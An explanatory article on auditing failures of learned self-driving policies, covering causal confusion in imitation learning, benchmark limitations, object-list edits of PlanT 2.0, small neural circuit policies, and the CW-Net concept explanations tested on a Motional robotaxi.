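# Interpretability and auditing of failures in autonomous driving policies

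## What is a driving policy, and what does it mean to audit one?

A driving policy is the learned program that turns a self-driving car's sensor data, or a description of the scene around the car, into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers adjust the internal numbers of a neural network until its output fits a large body of example driving, rather than writing rules by hand. Those numbers carry no labels, so when the car brakes unnecessarily or pulls out in front of a cyclist, nobody can simply look up the reason. Interpretability research tries to tie a network's behaviour to causes that people can name. An audit applies this research to failures, in a structured attempt to establish what a policy does wrong, why, how often, and whether a repair worked.

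### Three designs, and what an investigator can see in each

The older design divides the work among separate modules. One detects objects, another predicts where they will move, a third plans the path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. The modules exchange information a person can read, such as a box around each vehicle with its position and speed. After a collision with a pedestrian, an investigator can check the list of boxes. If the pedestrian is missing, the detector failed. Otherwise, a later module is at fault. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, consider this traceability the design's main advantage. Its drawback is that errors accumulate as they pass from module to module. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous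 Driving*, add that hand-written rules and interfaces often fail in complex or rare situations.

An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with one network, trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a plan. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a small neural network steered using a camera and a laser range finder. The parts of a modern end-to-end network exchange features, which are long arrays of numbers whose meaning emerged in training. An investigator can record all of these numbers and still not know which ones represent a pedestrian, if any do.

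Many end-to-end policies have some readable internal structure. UniAD and VAD, two of the most cited, have separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, and can output object boxes and motion forecasts. But the planner, which chooses the path, need not use these outputs. Chen and colleagues note that most imitation-based methods treat them as side tasks with no explicit effect on the driving decision. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when probed, UniAD handled perception and prediction well but its planning stage made little use of the results. A correct box around a pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that the pedestrian affected the plan.

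A vision-language-action model is a driving policy built on a large language model that also takes in images. Hu and colleagues distinguish single models, which produce the driving action themselves, from dual systems, in which a slow language model supplies a decision or advice and a faster planner works out the path. These models may give the investigator sentences as well as numbers, which Hu and colleagues regard as a gain in interpretability. Only experiments can show whether the written reasoning affects the path.

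### Planners that score candidate paths

One common kind of planner proposes several paths, scores each, and drives the one with the highest score. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, which samples physically possible paths and takes the one with the lowest learned cost, equivalent to the highest score. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner of this kind from the robotaxi company Motional. In DrivoR, a recent camera-based planner, one part of the network proposes the paths and another estimates several subscores for each, including the chance of avoiding a collision and the progress made.

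An invented scene shows how the choice comes about. A parked van blocks the lane, and the planner proposes three paths. Suppose it combines its subscores by the rule of NAVSIM, a test built from recorded driving, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable road, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Each runs from 0 to 1. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a path that scores zero on either scores zero overall, however fast or smooth it is. We assume DAC and C equal 1 for all three paths.

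| Candidate path | NC | TTC | EP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Pull out wide around it | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The car pulls out. Suppose a cyclist was coming the other way, and a sound estimate of NC for the wide path would have been 0.40. The path's total score would then have dropped to 0.37, and the car would have stopped. An auditor who can read the subscores can see that the wrong NC caused the car to pull out, though not why NC was wrong. The totals alone would show only that the wide path scored 0.87 and stopping scored 0.67. If instead the planner had never proposed stopping, even a perfect scorer could not have picked it, and engineers would have to fix the part that proposes paths.

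### Imitation and its shortcuts

Most end-to-end policies learn by imitation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, engineers collect pairs of a situation s and the action a that an expert driver took in it. They then adjust the policy π to minimise the average of ℓ(π(s), a), which measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. This error doesn't depend on the expert's reasons, so using any part of s that correlates with a can lower it, even if that part had no influence on the expert's decision.

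*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from footage filmed inside a car. The footage shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the driver closely by braking when the light is on. This policy fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking and stays off until the car brakes. If the dashboard is covered in the training images, the network has to use the view of the road instead, for example by braking when there is a pedestrian ahead.

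Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. Testing the policy on new recordings does not reveal the shortcut, because the light and the brake go together there too. De Haan and colleagues report results from an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V, which compared two policies of identical architecture, one of which also received the car's past positions. The policy with past positions made better predictions on unseen recordings, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

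Driving policies still often fail because they rely too much on the car's own motion. A car waiting at a red light is stationary with the brake on for many frames, and the rule "if stationary, brake" fits nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues point out that this correlation breaks only when the light turns green. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes part of the problem to architecture, since many designs give the planning stage direct access to the car's speed and other motion data, which lets it plan without using information about the scene.

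### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Open-loop testing gives the policy recorded sensor data and compares its plan with the recording. Closed-loop testing lets the policy drive, almost always in simulation, and face the consequences, so that each scene follows from what the car did before. The open-loop kind is cheap and can use real traffic. It also marks down a sensible plan that differs from the recorded one, such as merging a little later than the human did, and it cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes. Five test beds recur in the research:

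- CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders camera and laser data and reacts to the policy at every step.
- Bench2Drive runs on CARLA, in closed loop, with 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, so a full route with one red-light violation earns 70.
- nuScenes is a collection of real recorded drives. Researchers mostly use it open-loop, measuring how far the planned path lies from the recorded one.
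- nuPlan combines real recordings with a closed-loop simulator, in which planners usually receive maps and object positions in place of camera images.
- NAVSIM draws on real camera frames from nuPlan's recordings. The policy plans once, for four seconds, and a short simulation scores that path among vehicles that repeat their recorded movements. A second version adds artificially rendered viewpoints and traffic that reacts.

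NAVSIM does not fit neatly into either kind. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the second version, classes the first version as open-loop because it does not account for errors that build on one another.

How well a policy appears to drive can depend on the test. Across seven policies, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between distance from the recording and closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, with p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest distance of the seven but the second-lowest driving score. NAVSIM's scores correlated much more strongly with Bench2Drive's (0.90), though the comparison covered only eight policies and the two benchmarks ranked some of them differently.

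Even so, a high NAVSIM score does not show that a policy reacts to traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced DrivoR's view of the current scene with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. The planner still knew its own speed, acceleration and navigation command, but had no direct information about the vehicles and pedestrians present. It scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras. On Bench2Drive, the same substitution cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7. The paper attributes the NAVSIM result largely to the test's short horizon, over which the car's initial motion, such as braking, gives the planner a hint about what to do.

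### The auditor's five questions

If the car in the van example had pulled out and hit the cyclist, an audit would have to establish what happened, which part failed, what caused the failure, when it would recur, and whether the repair worked.

Establishing what happened is harder than it sounds, because the policy is seldom the only program that moves the car. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often discards the policy's steering and aims at the next point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed. Under the standard controller, a dummy driver that ignored its sensors and followed the route points at a steady speed had scored 48.57. Anyone diagnosing UniAD's steering from the standard runs would have been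 studying the controller much of the time. Investigators of real crashes similarly have to use vehicle logs to work out which program was moving the car.

Finding the part that failed means locating the error in the detector, the proposed paths, the scores or the controller, as far as the design allows. Finding the cause requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal quantity to see how the plan changes. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) set a planner's inputs to zero one at a time. Removing the overhead map of features that the network builds from its sensors made driving much worse, while removing the separate list of obstacles made no significant difference. The planner may still have used information about obstacles, since the overhead map may well contain them too. Recordings alone cannot establish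 the cause. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CADET* that a misleading cue that accompanies the expert's action in every recorded environment looks just like a cause, so their method also uses outside knowledge about whether the object could physically have affected the car's path.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A plausible explanation sounds right to the people who hear it, but it is faithful only if it names what actually caused the decision. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a Motional test car on a private track that stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist. In fact, the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. The emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too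 close. The driver's explanation was plausible because it fitted everything visible from the seat, but it was not faithful, and it would have led the driver to trust the planner in the very situation where it was failing.

Visual explanations can mislead in the same way. Attention maps highlight the parts of an image that a network weights most, but Chen and colleagues judge their faithfulness to be limited. A stricter check is to alter the supposed cause in the input. If the car is braking for the pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the input should change the plan, while removing a nearby hoarding should not.

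### Three senses of robustness

Whether a failure will recur depends on what changes after it. A driving policy is robust if it still behaves safely when something changes, and researchers use "robustness" for at least three kinds of change.

New settings are places or situations unlike those in training. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading policies, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 new safety scenarios, such as work zones and pedestrians in the road. LEAD's driving score was 39.95, compared with 94.70 on Bench2Drive, and SimLingo's was 41.00, compared with 85.07, even though both policies had trained in the same simulated towns. A new place can matter less than a new situation. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score in that city rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

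Altered inputs change what the sensors deliver, accidentally or deliberately, without changing the driving situation. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real frames to look as if they had been taken at night and measured how far the planned path moved, although nothing relevant to the plan had changed.

In hostile traffic, other road users act to make the car fail. *TerraTransfer* (2026) reports results on HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. Surrounding vehicles in HUGSIM may steer into the car and sometimes pass through other vehicles on the way. We learn little about the policy from such a crash because no driver could have foreseen it, so auditors have to check whether an attack was physically possible.

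A repair may hold against one of these changes and fail against another. It can also pass a test that it could not have failed. For example, Guo and colleagues' repair hides objects from the planner if a physics-based rating marks them as irrelevant. The obvious test, deleting irrelevant objects and checking that the plan stays the same, is uninformative if the same rating picks the objects, because the repair has already hidden them. A crude repair that hid every low-rated object scored a perfect 1.00 on every planner they tried, whether or not the diagnosis was right. They therefore chose the objects for their replacement tests without using that rating.

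## Can a driving policy be built so that its failures can be traced?

In the van example, an auditor could trace the collision to one wrong number because the planner kept its subscores separate. Designers can make other parts of a policy readable too. They can replace the camera images with a list of objects, use so few neurons that people can study each one, or train the image features to respond to separate parts of the scene. (Kenny and colleagues' CW-Net, which ties a planner's choice to named concepts, belongs to the same family.)

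### PlanT 2.0: a list of objects as input

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner for the CARLA simulator that works from a list of the objects around the car, supplied by the simulator, rather than from camera or laser data. Each entry gives the object's class, its speed, and a box showing its position, size and heading. The classes are vehicles, emergency vehicles, pedestrians, static objects, traffic lights and stop signs. For a light or a sign, the box marks the line where the car must stop. The planner also receives the next 20 metres of the route, the speed limit and a coarse overhead map of the road, but not the car's own speed.

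A transformer (the type of network used in language models) takes this input and produces two sets of points. Twenty evenly spaced path points determine the steering. Eight waypoints, one for each quarter of a second over the next two seconds, determine the speed. The controller calculates the target speed from the gap between the third and fourth waypoints, so a gap of 2.5 metres means 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h.

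PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a hand-written expert program with full access to the simulator's data. Its driving score on Bench2Drive was 92.4, and it finished 83.8% of the routes without an offence. The expert scored 97.0, and the best sensor-based policy in the comparison scored 86.8. PlanT 2.0 led the learned planners at the time, so generally poor driving does not explain its failures. A month later, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher score, 95.2, for a policy that drives from cameras, laser and radar.

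The object list makes interventions easy for an auditor, who can remove a cone by deleting one line and then rerun the planner with everything else unchanged. The same test on a camera-based policy requires a convincing edited image.

### What the edits exposed

Roadworks in the CARLA simulator consist of a large warning sign with cones behind it. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the sign in the car's lane, the planner PlanT 2.0 planned to drive straight into it. When they kept the cones but moved the whole site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, it planned to swerve as if the site were directly ahead. It had learned to change lanes when cones appeared, largely regardless of where they stood. The paper traces this to the training data, in which roadworks hardly varied and were the only source of static objects. Cones always coincided with a lane change,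 so the planner could imitate the expert without detecting whether anything blocked the road.

PlanT 2.0 also used the car's own heading as a shortcut. In four scenes, an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic left no room to pass. With the car pointing straight ahead, the model planned to go slowly or wait. The researchers then rotated the car in small steps, and at around 10 to 15 degrees the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, which would have taken the car into the oncoming traffic. The expert pulls out only once the road is clear, and the training data contain only successful drives, so a car that had begun to turn always had a clear road. Like the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example, the heading is an effect of the expert's decision to go. Training had included some artificially rotated positions, which weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

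The failure in the cut-in scenario, where a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car, has a longer causal chain. PlanT 2.0 often slowed before the vehicle moved, because CARLA's distinctive arrangement of the parked cars made the scenario predictable. But CARLA uses the approaching car's velocity to time when the vehicle pulls out, so braking early delays it. The car then comes closer to the stationary vehicle than it ever did in training. When the researchers placed the car less than 6 metres away, PlanT 2.0 planned to drive at 36 km/h and hit the vehicle. It could plan this even from a standstill, because the car's speed is not one of its inputs. A recording would show the car braking for no visible reason and then accelerating into a hazard. By moving the car step by step, the researchers found where its behaviour changed.

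The missing speed input caused another problem. With a pedestrian crossing ahead, the researchers raised only the speed limit, from 50 to 120 km/h, and the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They infer that PlanT 2.0 uses the limit as a proxy for its own speed and so plans for a longer braking distance. The planner drove worse in preliminary runs when they tried the obvious fix of adding its real speed to the input. They attribute this to causal confusion.

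Two other failures concern the shape of the path. The expert changes lanes in nearly the same way every time, and when the researchers put the car closer to an obstacle than usual, PlanT 2.0 did not turn more sharply and hit the obstacle with its planned path. It also sometimes grazed obstacles while passing them. The paper concludes that this error is in the planned path, because the expert uses the same controller and does not graze anything. The expert passes so close to obstacles that a small deviation is enough for a collision.

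### How far the diagnoses go

The edits show what PlanT 2.0 responds to, but tracing a failure to its origin in the training data requires an inference. That inference is convincing for the cones, because the failure so closely matches a gap in the data. Retraining the planner on varied roadworks and repeating the edits would test it directly. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles, wider safety margins and a less predictable expert, but leave these remedies for others to test.

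Nguyen and colleagues partly tested the general claim that the expert's habits cause the learner's failures. They changed PDM-Lite so that it no longer reacted to things the learner's cameras could not show, drove more slowly in darkness and heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming vehicles when turning across traffic. They retrained an existing policy, TransFuser++, on the same amount of data. Its score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with longer routes, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The expert drove no better than before, so the gain came from demonstrations that were easier to learn from. The result supports the general claim, but it doesn't confirm the diagnosis about the cones, because they changed several habits at once and did not vary the roadworks.

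The original study was also limited because it took place entirely in simulation and assumed perfect perception. On a real car, the object list would come from a detector, which can miss a cyclist or misplace a van. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that most of their findings should still carry over to sensor-based policies in CARLA, because the causes lie in data and an expert that those policies also use.

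The same three researchers later tested this in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), for which they built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single planned change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. The policies drove in closed loop, and the scores below are the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, out of 100.

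| Policy | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Object list | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |

PlanT 2.0 did depend on the cones, as diagnosed. Its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed them and left the warning sign. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone would. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign, which PlanT 2.0 ignored. Removing the sign reduced TransFuser++'s score on roadworks from 33 to 0. SimLingo's score fell only from 76 to 56, which led the researchers to suspect that TransFuser++ had learned the sign's appearance in the laser data. The pairs cover 17 kinds of scenario,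 with about six pairs each, so these figures come from only a few routes.

PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ were both trained on uniform roadworks, and both learned to react to a familiar object instead of the blocked lane, but the object differed between them. An auditor who used the PlanT 2.0 result to check how TransFuser++ reacted to cones would have missed the problem.

PlanT 2.0 also suffered the largest relative fall of all seven learned policies in the study. Its readable input helped the researchers find shortcuts but did not stop the policy from learning them. These shortcuts had barely shown up in ordinary benchmark scores. Bench2Drive, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe as the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, uses the same kinds of scene as the training data. PlanT 2.0 scored 93.3 on Bench2Drive without its map of the road, no worse than with it. Its designers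 suggest that many of the scenes require no awareness of the surroundings.

### Very small networks

An older approach keeps the sensors and shrinks the network. In 2020 Lechner, Hasani and colleagues introduced neural circuit policies in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. The design is inspired by the nervous systems of tiny animals such as threadworms, according to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*. Grosu reports in *Neural circuit policies* that 19 neurons turn 32 input features into steering commands through 253 connections. A conventional image network computes those features from the camera picture.

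The neurons form four layers, named sensory, inter-, command and motor neurons. Each neuron's activity x changes over time according to

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) × x + f × A

Here τ and A are constants, and f depends on the neuron's input and the network's activity. While f stays the same, x settles towards fA / (1/τ + f), and it does so faster when f is larger. The input thus controls both the level a neuron settles at and how quickly it responds.

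In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani claims that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". Nineteen neurons are certainly few enough to plot on one page. But the network was built for steering along a road, a much simpler task than the junctions and roadworks in CARLA, and the image network in front of it remains as opaque as any other. If that network mistakes a shadow for the kerb, the auditor sees only an unusual number arriving at a sensory neuron. (MIT CSAIL also credits the design with robustness, but means that it copes with noisy input, which is different from resisting an attack.)

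Nor does a small number of neurons guarantee that each has a role people can name, since several may share one behaviour. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, devised a way to check. They let a policy drive and recorded the activity of each neuron along with six facts about the car, including its speed, its distance from the lane centre and the curvature of the road. For each neuron they then fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that predicts the neuron's activity from those facts. One route through a tree might read "right of the lane centre, and pointing further right". Each such route serves as a description of a behaviour, and the researchers used three measures of how neatly the neurons divide these behaviours among themselves:

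- Response variance is how much a neuron's activity varies while the car is on the same route through the tree. Low values are better.
- The mutual information gap compares, for each behaviour, the neuron that reveals most about it with the runner-up. In simplified form it is (I₁ − I₂) / H, where I₁ and I₂ are the information the two neurons carry about the behaviour and H is the behaviour's entropy, the most that any neuron could carry. If H is 1 bit and the two neurons carry 0.7 and 0.2 bits, the gap is 0.5. A full calculation also corrects for behaviours that overlap.
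- Modularity is high if each neuron carries information about one behaviour and little about the rest.

The study compared six small network designs on lane-following in a simulator built from real footage. The neural circuit policy had the lowest variance (0.007, against 0.012 for the next best) and the largest gap (0.39, against 0.20), but came third on modularity. Another design, the gated recurrent unit, had slightly shorter trees, which should be easier to read. Designs with a larger gap tended to have simpler trees, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.77. These correlations are not significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.89 when there are only six designs.

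The best evidence that the trees capture something real comes from removing neurons. Wang and colleagues picked out three of the driving policy's eight command neurons that seemed dispensable. Two responded mostly to speed, and the third had no tree because none of the six facts predicted its activity. After removing any one of these three, the car still covered at least 97% of the distance before crashing. Removing any one of the other five cut this to between 3% and 29%. The trees had correctly predicted which neurons the policy could do without, but this doesn't show that each remaining neuron does what its tree describes.

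The method works less well for explaining the car's behaviour as it drives. The trees require exact facts that aren't available on the road, so the researchers trained a second model to infer a route through a neuron's tree from the neuron's activity. For the neural circuit policy, only about 60% of the conditions on the inferred routes were true at the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a study with human participants, explanations from neural circuit policies scored 0.97 for satisfaction, against 0.81 for the other designs. Accuracy was 0.65 against 0.60, a difference smaller than the reported spread, so there was little sign that participants understood more.

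The trees can only use facts that somebody chose to record, and they describe single moments, so they cannot express "braking since the van appeared". The number of trees also grows with the number of neurons. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to a larger network with 128 units, trained on a simulated running task, it produced so many rules that they had to compress the network's activity to make the rules readable.

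### Training image features to spread out

A third option is to change the training but keep the architecture. Image networks produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever a certain pattern appears in the picture. In an ordinary network, many maps respond to the same places, or weakly to the whole picture. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) adds a penalty to the training of TCP, a policy that drives with a single front camera, to make its maps respond to different places.

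The calculation first rescales each map so that its values add up to 1, then weights it by how active the map is overall. At each position in the picture it takes the highest value from any map, adds these up, and makes the sum negative to give the loss:

L = −Σ (over positions) max (over maps) s

If two equally active maps cover a picture with four positions and both respond only to the first, the highest values at the four positions are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the loss is −1. The loss is also −1 if both maps respond evenly everywhere, because the highest value at each position is then 0.25. If one map responds only to the first position and the other only to the third, the loss is −2. Training minimises the loss, so it favours concentrated maps that do not overlap. The auditor can then view the network's activity as a heat map over the camera picture.

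The new policy drove better on the LAV benchmark, a set of CARLA routes, where the average driving score over five runs rose from 53.1 to 61.9. Red-light violations and collisions with fixed objects both fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn chose the weight of the penalty on those same routes, and three of the six weights they tried gave scores between 43 and 48, well below the policy without the penalty. But the improvement held on the secret routes of CARLA's public leaderboard, where the new policy scored 70.7, compared with 58.6 for their own reproduction of TCP.

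It is less clear that the heat maps became better explanations. The highlighted area was compared with boxes drawn around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one of the four towns, the share of the boxes that the heat map covered rose from 9% to 30%, and results in the other towns were similar. The share of the heat map that fell on the boxes stayed at 2%, so the highlighted area must have grown roughly threefold. Its overlap with the road surface also rose, from 0.01 to 0.30. The network was evidently responding to more of the scene, including these objects, but the heat map did not single them out.

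The link to the car's actions is weak too. The paper correlates the strength of the heat map with the steering in each of the policy's two branches. In the branch that plans a path, the heat map accounted for about 3% of the variation in steering, up from 0.4%. In the branch that outputs controls directly, it accounted for 1.5%, down from 5%, although the paper presents this as a threefold gain. The paper did not test whether the car would still brake if a highlighted pedestrian were hidden. The penalty could have improved the driving by giving the policy more varied features, without making the heat map a faithful account of any decision.

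Some of the failures show how hard the heat maps are to interpret. On the LAV routes, the new policy committed more stop-sign offences than the original, 0.14 per kilometre against 0.09. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to speed. Most stop signs on those routes are painted on the road and visible only briefly, and the original policy drove so hesitantly that it often happened to be slow enough to comply. On the leaderboard, the new policy had about a third as many stop-sign offences as the original, which they attribute to better detection of distant upright signs. The explanation is reasonable, but it comes from the driving records and knowledge of the routes, not from the heat maps. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also show frames in which the network responded to the right region but the highlighted area only partly overlapped the box, so a low overlap score does not prove that the network missed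 the object.

### What a readable input leaves out

An auditor can get the firmest answers from PlanT 2.0 of all these designs, because its input can be changed one object at a time. But someone had to decide in advance what counts as an object. In one Bench2Drive scenario, oncoming vehicles drift into the car's lane and the car has to move to the right. Some of the rural roads have a fence on that side. The expert takes the fence into account and gives the oncoming traffic less room. PlanT 2.0 gets no information about fences, so it moved too far over and repeatedly scraped along them.

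Editing the object list could not have revealed this failure, because the fence was not on the list. The researchers noticed it because the car kept crashing in the same kind of place. Other omissions are deliberate, such as pedestrians who are standing still. If they were listed, the car would wait for a pedestrian who was programmed to wait for the car. Leaving them out solves this problem in the simulator, but it also means that the list omits a person standing still in the road.

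Adding the missing details takes much more computation. A transformer compares every object with every other, so doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples that part of the computation. The overhead map divides the road into 50-centimetre squares, which are too coarse to show a fence. Covering the same area with 10-centimetre squares would take 25 times as many.

Policies that use raw sensor data avoid this gap, but they may fail to use that data. In the *Fail2Drive* tests, TransFuser++ drove into large obstacles that were clearly visible in its laser data, without drawing a bounding box around them. In another test, it detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

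## Do explanations correct what people believe about the car?

An auditor can inspect PlanT 2.0 because its designers built it around a list of objects. CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) adds something readable to an existing planner. Kenny and colleagues at MIT and Motional described it in a 2024 preprint, and the final paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. They ran it on a real robotaxi with a safety driver at the wheel, so they could study whether explanations changed what people believed about the car.

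### How CW-Net puts names into the decision

Motional's planner scores candidate paths, and the car follows the best one. Most of the network converts information about the scene into features, and a last layer converts the features into scores. The researchers replaced that last layer with two new parts. A concept classifier uses the features to estimate how likely each named concept is to apply, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". A new scoring layer then computes the scores from those estimates alone. The rest of the network stays frozen, meaning that its learned weights do not change during the new training.

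CW-Net draws on concept bottleneck models. These force a network to make its prediction from concepts that people understand, which experts usually define in advance (MIT, *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, 2026). According to MIT News, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes, each with several concept labels, and designed it to copy the original planner's decisions. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed from that of leading planners by less than 1% (*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, 2026).

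Suppose the car can either carry on or stop. The classifier gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a value of 0.9 for the path that carries on and 0.1 for the path that stops. If the scoring layer has learned to lower a path's score for that concept, the car stops, and the display can show the reason while it brakes. If both estimates had been 0.1, the car might have driven on. The researchers call such explanations causally faithful because the concepts on the display are part of the calculation that chose the path.

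### Three unexpected stops

In one of the road cases, the car got stuck beside parked vehicles. A driver in this position cannot easily tell whether the planner gave the path around the vehicles a low score or never proposed it. CW-Net can help only with the first possibility, because it explains scores and not the list of candidate paths.

In another case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped. The display indicated "approaching stopped vehicle". Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data, and writes that the explanation helped the team resolve the problem. The evidence that the planner hallucinated a vehicle is less direct than the evidence that the car would stop without the cone, because it comes from the display rather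 than an intervention. A stronger test would hold the stopped-vehicle concept at zero and check whether the planner then drove on. Tracing the error to the training data would take a further experiment, such as retraining the planner on different scenes.

The third case is the cyclist on the test track. MIT News reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. But Tomov and an article in the AI newsletter The Rundown, *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, both report that the car's perception system did detect the cyclist. The experimental planner was not set up to receive that information, and a rule-based backup system braked instead. So the driver was right that the car had detected the cyclist, and wrong only in thinking that the planner had stopped the car.

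The low value for "close to cyclist" made the driver more cautious before anyone had found the cause. Because the network is frozen, the classifier can use only the planner's own features, which contain little evidence of a cyclist when the planner receives no information about cyclists. This helps to explain the low value. A separate detector connected to the cameras would have shown a cyclist on the display and hidden the fault.

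### What the user studies measured

The preprint reports an online study with 120 people, in which average agreement with the wrong belief about the car was 3.37 with explanations and 5.46 without. This is a large difference, but people can give up a wrong belief without finding the right one. For example, a driver who stops blaming the cone may start blaming the kerb. The measure also cannot show how often an explanation would lead someone to give up a correct belief.

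The Rundown describes studies from the *Nature* paper that differ in size and in what they compare. One online study involved nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts. Another analysed data from 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared the concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a harder test than comparing explanations with nothing, because almost any extra information might help people anticipate what a car will do. The researchers reported that the concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events.

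These results show what people expect, but not whether they would intervene in time. Motional made the public-road recordings for the 99-person study with a human driving instead of the planner, and online participants could not brake. According to The Rundown, the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, which they may not have in an emergency. The choice of planner may also have improved the results. Tomov says that Motional used an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", which gave the explanations more faults to expose than a better planner would have.

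### What a concept's name is worth

Eoin Kenny, the paper's lead author, told MIT News that causal faithfulness "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". It guarantees that the planner computed its scores from the concept values, but not that the concepts' names are right.

In the preprint, the concept classifier had a precision of 23%, meaning that 23% of the concepts it reported were present, and a recall of 77%, meaning that it reported 77% of the concepts that were present. If a cyclist were close to the car in 30 of 1,000 moments of driving, a classifier with this precision and recall would report a close cyclist in 100 moments and be wrong in 77 of them. It would report no close cyclist in the other 900 moments and be wrong in only 7 of them.

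Most reports of a cyclist in this example are therefore false alarms, but a report still raises the chance of a cyclist from 3% to 23%. A low value is usually right, mainly because cyclists are rare. On the test track, the driver could see a cyclist. When a cyclist is present, a classifier with 77% recall would give a low value 23% of the time even if the planner was working properly. Repeated low values are better evidence of a planner fault, unless the classifier makes the same mistake on the same scene each time. The team's later analysis established the cause.

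MIT News says that CW-Net's large training set enables it to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The preprint's figures do not support that description, and The Rundown reports that the published paper's supplementary results also show classification errors. But The Rundown also notes that a concept can be wrong about the scene and still accurately reflect the planner's mistaken internal representation. On this view, the phantom vehicle was the planner's own error, and the display correctly showed it.

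This is a good defence of CW-Net as an explanation of the planner that is driving, but a weaker one if the aim is to audit the original planner, which has no concept classifier. If the false reading comes from the frozen features, the original planner probably has the same problem. If it comes from the new classifier, the explanation method has introduced the fault. Driving the original planner past the same spot would help show which is the case.

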